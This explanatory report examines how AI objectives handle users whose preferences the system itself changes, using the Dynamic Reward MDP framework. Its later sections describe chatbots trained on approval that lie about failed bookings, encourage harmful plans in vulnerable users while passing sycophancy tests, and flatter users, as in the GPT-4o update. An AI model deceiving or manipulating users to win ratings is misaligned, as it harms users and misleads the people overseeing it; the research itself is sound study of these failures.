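# Choosing an objective for AI systems that change what their users want

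## The problem, and a model that makes it precise

A recommender system is software that chooses what each user of a service sees next, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video or the products at the top of a page. Designers give the system an objective, which is a rule for scoring its results, and it learns to act in ways that score highly. The usual score counts clicks, likes or minutes of watching, on the assumption that these indicate what the user wants. Designers of chatbots that give advice or company face much the same task. Both kinds of system are meant to give users what they want, but their output also helps change what users want.

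Suppose a feed serves a user who has never cared about running. A few good videos about marathons may start her running, and a year later she is glad of every such video she gets. A different selection might have drawn her towards a political party or into a conspiracy theory. In each case, the person she becomes may well approve of the content that changed her. The designers can't avoid this problem by building the feed to leave her as she is, because it has to show something, and whatever it shows will have some effect, if only by displacing other content.

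Such effects do occur, though their size is a separate question. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of YouTube recommendations that turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023; nearly 5,000 completed the study. Among people used to the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm ended up with somewhat more conservative views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. The shift was small, about 0.12 of a standard deviation on a combined index, and party identification did not detectably move. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to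 it. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards. A chronological feed of followed accounts then serves wants that the algorithm helped to produce.

### Why "give people what they want" is not yet an instruction

Even at a single moment, people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Someone who watches a video to the end may be delighted with it or may think it a waste of time, and *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that a system that looks only at behaviour cannot tell these viewers apart. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports a study in which X's algorithm favoured posts at odds with users' stated values. The researchers suspect that users were replying to posts they disliked, which would raise a score that counts replies.

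Better measurement might fix that, but it would not fix a further problem. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Both requests are sincere. Suppose the designers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health proved easier during training than improving her diet. Alice would end up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Her satisfaction would be real, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would have been horrified. "Give Alice what she wants" is compatible with both improving her diet and soothing her worries, because it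 doesn't specify whether to follow her earlier or later wishes.

### Manipulation and paternalism

A designer who picks the wrong Alice can go wrong in two directions, and each has a name with a long and disputed history.

Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposals into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential version of the first view, in which manipulation is hidden influence. This definition fits software fairly well, since few users could say why they were shown a given post. But it leaves out nagging and guilt trips, which many people consider manipulative even though they are obvious. *Responsible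 Personalisation* (2026), a study of robots that adapt to their users, instead emphasizes steering that mainly serves the system's or designer's objectives at the expense of the user's reflective interests.

Here, manipulation means influence that works covertly or bypasses a person's judgement, in ways they would object to. Pressure that exploits a weakness counts as bypassing judgement. The definition does not require intent, because a feed that maximises clicks may have no intentions.

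Some influence is unavoidable because every selection in a feed has effects, but this does not justify picking the selection whose effects score best. Defenders of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to help people choose better) have made a similar appeal to unavoidability, pointing out that a cafeteria manager must put some food at eye level. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers will inevitably bump into one another, but this does not make it permissible to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

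Paternalism is easier to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only in the belief that this will improve the other's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. This report uses "paternalism" to mean overriding a person's present wishes for what is taken to be their own good. It need not be wrong. Many people would accept what the encyclopedia calls weak paternalism, which corrects only the means someone has chosen to their own ends, as when a law makes people who prefer safety to convenience wear seatbelts. Strong paternalism corrects the ends themselves, as when a law makes a motorcyclist wear a helmet even though she prefers the wind in her hair to safety.

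Both definitions depend on the person's point of view, which can change. Manipulation is defined by what the person "would object to", and paternalism by their "present wishes" and whether they consented. An assistant that refuses Alice fast food because of her standing order is following an instruction she consented to earlier, but it overrides what she wants now that she is hungry. A user whom a feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist may not object at all. So a system that always defers to the user's present wishes can end up endorsing a manipulation that has already succeeded, while one that discounts those wishes as the product of manipulation is being paternalistic if it is wrong.

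### The ordinary model, with one fixed scale of value

Describing this problem exactly requires a model. The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states $S$ the world can be in and a set of actions $A$ the AI can take. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, based on the state, action and next state. In a feed, the state might be the available posts and what the user has already seen, the action the choice of the next post, and the reward 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

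A policy $\pi$ is a complete rule saying what the AI does in every situation. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps the AI takes into account. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

which says: follow policy $\pi$, average the reward at each step over whatever chance brings, and add up these averages from step 0 to the last step.

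The formula has a single reward function $R$, which assigns the same value to the same event at step 0 and at step 5,000. That is right for chess but wrong for a user whose values change over years of using a feed. Carroll and colleagues built their extension to account for such changes.

### Letting the scale change

They call the extended model a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP. It has five components:

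- a set of states $S$, describing the world outside the person's head;
- a set of cognitive states $\Theta$, each of which, written $\theta$, covers everything in the person's mind that affects their evaluations;
- a set of actions $A$ open to the AI;
- a transition function $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next state of mind together, given the present ones and the AI's action;
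- a family of reward functions $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, one for each cognitive state.

The model represents influence through its transition function, in which the person's next state of mind can depend on the AI's action. The report uses "self" to mean the person in one cognitive state.

Each self evaluates every possible step, including steps that would take place while the person was in some other state of mind. People already have views about how others should treat them when they are drunk, in love, or senile. Carroll and colleagues want the model to represent such judgements, including a person's disapproval of a future in which they are happily manipulated.

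Carroll and colleagues deliberately define cognitive states broadly, to include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They do not think that every change in these is a change of values. Someone who declines breakfast because they have just eaten it, for example, still has the same values. They group these things together because they define a person's reward function in a given cognitive state as whatever the best available technique for learning people's evaluations would infer, and existing techniques do not separate what a person values from what they believe or how hungry they are. As a result, teaching someone a fact can count as changing their reward function.

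Making a single reward function depend on both the state of the world and the person's state of mind does not by itself solve the problem. A step that begins with the person in $\theta_t$ and ends with them in $\theta_{t+1}$ still needs a score, and the two selves may disagree about it. The designer still has to choose how to settle that disagreement. Always using the present self's score adopts one answer to the whole question without arguing for it.

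### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues' central example has one state of the world, two states of mind and two actions. Bob begins as an ordinary user, natural Bob. At each step the AI can either do nothing or influence him by showing him conspiracy content. Whatever his current state of mind, he will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step if the AI influences him and natural Bob if it does nothing. Natural Bob and conspiracy-theorist Bob score the two actions as follows.

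| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants never to see conspiracy content, even if he becomes a believer and would enjoy it. Influenced Bob wants to see it always, even if he stops believing.

A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total when that one self marks every step:

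$$EU_\theta(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right].$$

The only change from the ordinary formula is the subscript on $R$, which stays the same at every step however much the person changes. Let $k$ be the number of steps, out of $H$, on which a policy influences Bob (the expected number, if the policy involves chance). Natural Bob gives the policy 10 for each step without influence and −100 for each step with it, for a total of $10H - 110k$. Influenced Bob's total is $200k - 100H$. Since natural Bob's total falls as $k$ increases and influenced Bob's rises, natural Bob's best policy has $k = 0$, influenced Bob's has $k = H$, and no policy is best for both. Over ten steps, never influencing earns 100 from natural Bob and −1,000 from influenced Bob, while always influencing earns −1,000 and 1,000. Influencing on five of the ten steps earns −450 and 0,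 so natural Bob would still prefer no influence and influenced Bob would still prefer influence at every step.

This is what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best by the lights of every self the person could become, or in symbols

$$\nexists\, \pi \ \text{ such that } \ \forall\, \theta \in \Theta: \ \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} EU_\theta(\pi').$$

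Here $\Theta$ contains only reachable states of mind, meaning those that some policy could bring about. Changing preferences do not always produce ambiguity. A beginner and a fluent speaker may differ greatly in how much they enjoy a language lesson and still agree on which course of lessons is best, in which case the designer can use that course. An ordinary MDP is the limiting case in which there is only one self, so no disagreement is possible.

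Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers as scores that Bob might plausibly give if asked in each state of mind, and they admit that the ambiguity depends on this choice. But it depends only on the two selves ranking the two actions in opposite orders. Multiplying or dividing all of influenced Bob's scores by a thousand changes neither self's favourite policy. The sizes of the scores begin to matter when an objective adds one self's scores to the other's. For example, if each step is scored by the self Bob is at that step, influence wins whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

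The example is unrealistic in a different way, because Bob recovers as soon as the AI stops influencing him. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people off X's algorithm, those people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The example would be just as ambiguous if the influence lasted, since neither total depends on how quickly Bob recovers.

### What the designer still has to choose

If the selves disagree, somebody has to say how their verdicts bear on the result. In the model this takes the form of an optimality criterion, $U(\xi)$. The symbol $\xi$ stands for a whole course of events: every state of the world, every state of mind and every action, from beginning to end. $U$ gives each course of events one number, and the best policy under $U$ is the one that makes the expected number highest:

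$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \pi}\left[U(\xi)\right].$$

In Bob's case, letting natural Bob mark every step is one choice of $U$, and letting influenced Bob do so is another.

The special difficulty lies entirely in choosing $U$. Once the designer has chosen it, the mathematics of optimisation can handle people who change. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any DR-MDP and any $U$ there is an ordinary MDP with exactly the same best policies. In this MDP, the state at each step contains the entire history so far, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is $U(\xi)$.

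### Influence, and compared with what

People change without any help from AI. To say that a system has influenced someone, one therefore needs something to compare with, and Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the AI does nothing at every step. Write $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of cognitive states a person passes through. Under the inaction policy each possible sequence has some probability, and these probabilities together describe how the person would have developed anyway. A policy $\pi$ influences the person if it changes them:

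$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

Left alone, Bob is certain to stay natural at every step. A policy that shows him conspiracy content at the start influences him, because it makes him a believer at the next step. A policy also influences a person if it keeps them from changing when they otherwise would have. For a real feed, it is far from clear what "doing nothing" would be, a practical problem that comes up again when interpreting the evidence.

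There is an influence incentive when every optimal policy under the chosen objective influences the person, that is, when the inequality above holds for every optimal $\pi^*$. If influenced Bob marks all the steps, there is such an incentive, because the only optimal policy is to influence him constantly. If natural Bob marks them, there is none. The condition is strict, because a single optimal policy that leaves the person's development alone is enough for there to be no incentive. But the definition is also broad, because it doesn't require the AI to gain anything from the change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards an AI purely for acting at random. If the random behaviour happens to change people, their definition counts an influence incentive, where narrower definitions in the earlier literature would have counted an accidental side effect. They prefer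 the broad definition because such accidents can also do harm.

Influence in this sense is not necessarily manipulation, and it is often the purpose of a product, such as a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The inequality compares effects on people's states of mind, regardless of how they were produced, so an honest argument and a clever lie with the same effect count as equal influence. The model also cannot easily represent people's views about how their minds should change, because its reward functions score what the AI does and what happens in the world, without separately scoring the change from one state of mind to another. Someone who would not mind changing their politics if good arguments persuaded them has what the literature calls a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. The model can reflect this only indirectly, through the scores for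 particular actions.

Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reachable reward function and exactly how the AI moves people among them. No designer knows this about any actual user, but the assumption makes the designer's task easier, so it biases the model against their pessimistic conclusion. If a designer who knew everything about what each self wants would still face Bob's problem, more data will not solve it.

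### Open-ended settings

Most designers would let natural Bob decide, so the feed would show him no conspiracy theories. They would base that choice on what they know about conspiracy theories, which is not in the table of scores. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for a story about a personal trainer who nudges a tired woman to exercise, and there people's intuitions tend to favor the opposite choice.

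This does no harm in a single small case, because the designer knows which story applies and can choose $U$ to fit. The designer can't do that in an open-ended setting, meaning one where the AI will have a great many different opportunities to influence people, most of which nobody has examined or even foreseen, and one objective has to handle them all. Social media is the standard example. The same feed can draw people towards or away from hobbies, travel destinations, political parties and much else that no one has categorised. In each case, someone might have rated the content poorly before seeing it but be glad of it later. If the designers adopt the rule that suited Bob, and always go by what the person wanted before seeing the content, they also rule against the woman who took up running. They could add exceptions for sport, music and every other topic they thought of, but the feed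 would still be making choices about the topics they missed.

An objective for such a system therefore has to carry over to cases its designers never considered. The proposals fall into six families.

- The simplest let people judge the AI's actions as they experience them, or look back and judge the whole course of events at the end.
- Others give the decision to the person as they were before the AI arrived, or as they would have become without it.
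- A designer can instead try to remove the incentive to influence, by forbidding any change from the natural course of development or by having the AI ignore the future.
- Some look past what people happen to want, to what they would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly, or to what makes their lives go well.
- It is also possible to give every self a say, either by weighing their verdicts against one another or by acting only where all of them prefer the result to inaction.
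- The last family gives up on a single objective and puts rules and limits on how an AI may change people, as Kanwal and Tran do when they ask that changes in preference be ones people endorse on reflection and that the AI's part in them stay within bounds.

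## Judging by what people want at the time or afterwards

A user knows far more about her own life than the designers of her feed do, which is a good reason to let her judge the results. If she enjoys the marathon videos while she watches them, or is glad a year later that she saw them, the designers have little basis for telling her that the feed has served her badly.

### The case for letting the person judge

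In 2019 the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this idea into a standard for nudges. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a nudge is legitimate if it leaves the person better off, "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Paul and Sunstein's *As Judged by Themselves* (2025) applies the same test to legal interventions and connects it with the liberal political tradition. Letting people decide whether an intervention has helped them respects their judgement. It may also promote their welfare, to the extent that they are best placed to know whether a choice has made them better off.

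The point about knowledge matters more when tastes change. Before she took up running, the user would have rated a marathon video poorly, but she was guessing. Now that she runs, she has tried life both ways. The philosopher Krister Bykvist argued in 2006 that people choosing between futures should consider who they could become and how they would then evaluate their lives.

The alternatives also give reason for distrust, because each lets someone or something overrule a satisfied person. If a company discounts its users' enjoyment because its feed may have warped their tastes, it has to decide which tastes are warped, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

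### Two formulas

One way to make the person the judge is to let each self score the step it lives through. This is real-time reward:

$$U_{\text{RT}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Each subscript $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step $t$, so the scale changes whenever the person does. The rationale is that whoever experiences a moment should be the one to evaluate it. Final reward instead lets the last self look back and score everything:

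$$U_{\text{FR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the person's state of mind after the last step. The main argument for this version is that people often understand their lives better in retrospect. Of the two versions, this one is also closer to Paul and Sunstein's standard, which is based on a judgement made after the event. Neither formula has a term for how the person reached the state of mind from which they judge.

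Paul and Sunstein acknowledge that their standard sometimes gives no answer, because some experiences transform people so thoroughly that they might be happy with either choice. A feed could turn the same user into a devoted runner or a devoted chess player, and she would be glad either way. Paul and Sunstein think that a direct appeal to welfare may settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the two lives are comparable. The formulas do give an answer, because they compare the sizes of the scores, but much of the dispute over them is about whether that comparison is meaningful.

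### What the formulas recommend for Bob

Bob begins as natural Bob, who scores inaction at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. Once influenced, he scores inaction at −100 and conspiracy content at 100. The table gives the totals for never influencing him and for influencing him at every step.

| Horizon | Real-time: never | Real-time: always | Final: never | Final: always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
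| 2 steps | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob earns the higher total over any horizon of three steps or more, because natural Bob's objection counts only at the first step, while influenced Bob's approval counts at every later step. A stronger objection only raises the number of steps needed. If natural Bob scored conspiracy content at −1,000, the threshold would be 13 steps. At −10,000 it would be 113, which a heavy user of a feed might get through in an evening.

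Final reward favours influence even with a single step, because it uses only what Bob wants after he has been influenced. Natural Bob's objections don't count, however strong they were.

These results look much better in the personal trainer story, where the tired woman puts up with one unwelcome nudge and is glad of all the rest. Anyone who wants to reject both objectives because of Bob would also have to justify that to her.

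### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues generalise the pattern in their Theorem 1. It covers cases with finitely many states, two selves and no element of chance. The person starts as the first self and becomes the second only if the AI takes a particular action in a particular situation that it can reach. There is no way back. Let $\bar r_1$ be the highest long-run average reward per step that the AI can achieve while leaving the person as they are, and $\bar r_2$ the average that some policy achieves once the person has changed, with each self scoring its own steps. If

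$$\bar r_2 - \bar r_1 > \epsilon$$

for some positive number $\epsilon$, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

The proof constructs a policy that beats every policy without influence. It takes the shortest route to the situation in which influence is possible, changes the person, and from then on does whatever earns $\bar r_2$. The detour and the change may lose reward, but they take a fixed number of steps, so the loss has a fixed size. Afterwards, the policy's advantage averages more than $\epsilon$ per step, so at some horizon the total advantage exceeds the loss. Because the model is finite, there are only finitely many rival policies, so some horizon is long enough to beat them all. Beyond that horizon, no policy that leaves the person unchanged can be optimal.

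The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, since he recovers when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is the same. The result is worrying because the second self need only be slightly easier to please, and the first self's opinion of the change affects only how long the horizon has to be. But the theorem doesn't show that the change is bad, since a tutor whose pupil comes to love reading also satisfies the condition. Simply shortening the horizon is not a cure, partly because a long horizon can discourage influence that puts people off a service, as clickbait does.

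### Influence that neither self wants

At least one of Bob's selves favours the influence. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which a person moves between two states of mind just as Bob does, but both selves oppose the influence. It is still optimal under real-time reward.

| | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Each self prefers inaction by five points at every step. Both therefore agree that the best policy is never to influence the person, so it is clear what the system should do. But the changed self rates everything 20 points higher, so maximising real-time reward means keeping the person in the changed state for as long as possible. Over ten steps, the optimal policy under this objective is to influence the person nine times and then stop, because influence at the last step would bring no later reward.

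| | Never influence | Influence nine times, then stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original self's total | 50 | 5 |
| Changed self's total | 250 | 205 |
| Real-time reward | 50 | 185 |

Final reward gives a different and odder result on the same numbers. The best policy is to leave the person alone for nine steps and influence them in the tenth. The generous self then evaluates all ten steps and awards 245, whereas the original self would have awarded 50 for ten steps of inaction. Both selves would have preferred that the last intervention not happen, and its only effect is to change which self evaluates the steps.

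Subtracting 20 from both of the changed self's scores would make them 5 and 0, the same as the original self's. This would remove the incentive to influence without changing either self's preferences. Likewise, dividing influenced Bob's scores by a thousand would stop the AI from influencing Bob at any horizon under real-time reward, though his influenced self would want conspiracy content just as consistently. So whether the AI changes someone can depend on features of the scores that have nothing to do with what any of that person's selves wants the AI to do.

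### The defence, and whether the scores are comparable

A committed defender of real-time reward can accept all this. The defender would say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off with one dreadful step and nine wonderful ones than with ten merely pleasant ones, and that our discomfort comes from things we know about conspiracy theories that the scores leave out, such as the harm believers may do to others. In the second example, the person moves from a life worth 5 a step to one worth about 20. That might describe someone recovering from depression, who rated everything low beforehand, including the treatment. Carroll and colleagues concede that one could read their example this way, as a reason to doubt that agreement among a person's selves is enough to decide what the AI should do. They would rather respect the agreement, because otherwise the AI would be overriding all of those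 selves.

The defender who says "if the numbers are right" assumes a great deal, including that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. The philosopher James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" view in 1986, and others have argued that the shape of a life matters as well as its total. Carroll and colleagues do not pursue this criticism, since every objective they compare adds up rewards.

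They put more weight on comparability. Real-time reward treats influenced Bob's 100 as ten times natural Bob's 10, which requires a common scale for the two selves. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether different people's satisfactions can share a scale, and much the same dispute arises over one person at different times. Even if such a scale exists, the designer still has to measure people's positions on it, and existing methods infer scores from choices and ratings. A user who clicks on twice as many posts as she did last year may be happier, more bored, or less discriminating.

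If natural Bob truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could have given the influence a score low enough to outweigh all the later approval. Over ten steps, −1,000 would do it, since influence would then total −100 and inaction 100. But he would be choosing his score to get a result, as a voter might exaggerate a preference to swing an election, and scores chosen this way don't measure how good or bad anything is. Influenced Bob can do the same by raising his 100 to 130, which brings the total for influence to 170, so influence wins again. Natural Bob can respond with a still lower number, and so on without end.

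The defence is therefore strongest when there is a trustworthy measure of how well each moment goes, on one scale for all of a person's selves, but such a measure is very hard to get. With one, it would be reasonable to favour a change that made someone's life go much better. Clicks and thumbs-up ratings fall far short of this. The unanimity example is not quite decisive either, because the model's reward functions do not directly score changes of mind. Someone might dislike each dose of a treatment and still want to become the person it produces.

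### Approval that the influence produced

Even with accurate scores, both objectives let the AI influence the preferences by which it is judged. The user's approval is then weak evidence that the influence was good, since successful manipulation would also produce it. Final reward is more vulnerable to this problem because it ignores the earlier selves' evaluations, and Carroll and colleagues describe it as a carte blanche for influence. Paul and Sunstein's standard has the same weakness if the nudge changed the person's preferences by manipulation, which is why the philosopher Richard Pettigrew asks for the person's agreement both before and after the nudge.

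Under real-time reward, the AI does best by turning users into people who give the highest scores to what it can easily supply. Such a person could well be undemanding and approve of almost anything, so the AI doesn't need to draw anyone to a particular cause. The assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health instead of improving her diet is changing her in this way.

Approval may still count when the AI caused it. The feed produced the runner's gratitude for the marathon videos as much as it produced the conspiracy theorist's enthusiasm, so a rule that ignored all approval the AI caused would ignore both. To tell the two cases apart, a designer needs to know how the change happened or what the person would think if they knew more, and neither objective uses that information.

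### How existing systems come close to these objectives

Some companies come close to maximising $U_{\text{RT}}$ through the data they use, though none sets out to do so. When a recommender learns by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), the reward is usually engagement, such as clicks. Each click depends on the user's state of mind at that moment. Adding up expected clicks over a long sequence of recommendations therefore amounts to adding up real-time rewards, even if nobody has modelled the user's changing tastes. The system only has to learn from its data that some sequences of posts lead to more clicks later. Most deployed recommenders, however, optimise for the near term.

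Chatbots are a less clear case. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and further training makes the chatbot produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Since the raters judge a response after reading it, Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, with each word or fragment of a word as a step that may sway the reader before they judge the whole. They admit that the analogy stretches the idea of preference change. The objective resembles real-time reward if users instead rate each message as they go and training maximises the sum, and final reward if they rate the whole conversation once at the end.

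It also matters who does the rating. Paid raters often judge conversations they took no part in, and the chatbot usually has no information about the raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a chatbot trained on their approval can learn tricks that work on people like them.

### Training on users' approval: an early experiment

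Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when approval from users becomes the target. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and let it converse with simulated users. Other language models played the users and supplied their ratings. In each round, training made the model more like its highest-rated conversations and less like its lowest-rated ones. The conversations grew out of about 128,000 opening prompts in 28 variants of four settings:

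- In therapy-style talks, users wanted to drink, gamble, steal or do something else harmful, and rated the chatbot well if it encouraged them.
- Users asking for a booking could not see that the booking tool had failed, and disliked hearing about the error.
- Others were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If they did, they had a good experience, which could improve their later ratings.
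- Users with political questions revealed their opinions in the asking.

The original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had gone through, leave out the dangers of risky behaviour and agree with extreme political views. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

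In one experiment, the researchers made only a small minority of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement and gave the model background information about each user. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Judged by the objective, this is good personalisation, because each kind of user gets the response they will rate highly. The problem was also hard to detect, since the model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

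The remedies were disappointing. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the test scores. Using a second model to screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about completed bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking at all. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. If that written reasoning can be believed, an objective meant to keep out outside judgement had produced a chatbot that manipulated people on paternalistic grounds.

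It is uncertain how far this carries over to real people, since the experiment included none. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting in particular was unrealistic, but argue that the 2% result makes realism less important, because a few users like the simulated ones would be enough to produce the harmful behaviour. The experiment is also better evidence about exploiting people's judgement than about changing their values. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and believing a false report of a booking does not change a user's values. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm, so the experiment left the long-run incentive in Theorem 1 largely untested.

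### Sycophancy since 2025

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

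Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company went with the users. In effect, it trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result, so the check was biased in the same way as the training. After the full release, users' feedback also helped the company recognise the mistake within two days. One quick form of users' judgement had failed, and in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

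Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a small bias towards agreement grows in training. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, and $r(x,y)$ the learned reward. In an idealised version of RLHF, the trained model's probabilities are

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)},$$

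where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high reward and $Z_x(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees half the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. With $\beta = 1$ the trained model agrees 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 2$ it agrees 88% of the time. If the original model agreed only 1% of the time, $\beta = 1$ would raise this to less than 3%, so a model that is confident of the facts has some protection. In general, the trained model agrees more often exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among agreeing responses than among the others. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can be enough, even if agreement earns less on average.

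Rewards that favoured agreement were common in their experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, while otherwise changing its behaviour as little as possible. The penalty is useful when a user is wrong about a fact. It is less clear what it should apply to when a user asks a chatbot to share their enthusiasm for a hobby or a political cause.

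The bias exists in real ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic preference data that found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Another study it describes found that in 48% of moral conflicts, models sided with the user whichever party the user was. Human feedback may not be the only cause, because a model can also pick up agreeable habits from the text it is first trained on. Few studies have separated the two causes by comparing the same model before and after later training.

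*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, from October 2025, is the most direct test of users as judges of advice. It found that 11 leading models of the time endorsed what users had done 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, sycophantic responses weakened participants' intentions to act considerately towards others. Yet participants rated those responses as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They gave these ratings before seeing how following the responses would affect the friendship or marriage in question, so they might have judged the responses differently afterwards. That holds even if, as a defender of Paul and Sunstein's standard could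 object, the researchers are outside judges too, with their own idea of how people should behave in a quarrel.

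## Judging by what people wanted before the AI, or would have wanted without it

Training on users' approval goes wrong because the AI can change the people who give it. One remedy is to judge the AI only by what its users wanted beforehand. A feed can't alter what Bob wanted yesterday, so if only those wishes count, there seems to be nothing to gain by changing what he wants today.

Judging by what users wanted earlier also has some moral appeal. The earlier self signed up for the service, so only that self gave consent before the company's influence began. Alice asked her assistant to put her earlier wishes first when she told it to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. The company also no longer has to decide which of its users' present tastes its feed has warped, provided it asked them early enough what they wanted.

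### Letting the first self score everything

Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective initial reward:

$$U_{\text{IR}}(\xi) = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's cognitive state at the first step, and it stays in the subscript no matter how much the person changes. If Bob starts out as natural Bob, the best policy at any horizon is to leave him alone, because the sum never includes influenced Bob's high scores.

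Initial reward also gives the right answer in the case where the influence was optimal under real-time reward even though both selves opposed it. If every self agrees that a policy is best, the first self does too, so the policy is optimal under initial reward. Initial reward also doesn't require a common scale for different selves' scores, since it uses only the first self's.

Some AI development already resembles judging a system by what its users wanted before they used it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training against a fixed reward model can be seen as optimizing this "initial reward" objective, provided the reward model captures what the user wanted at the start.

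### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

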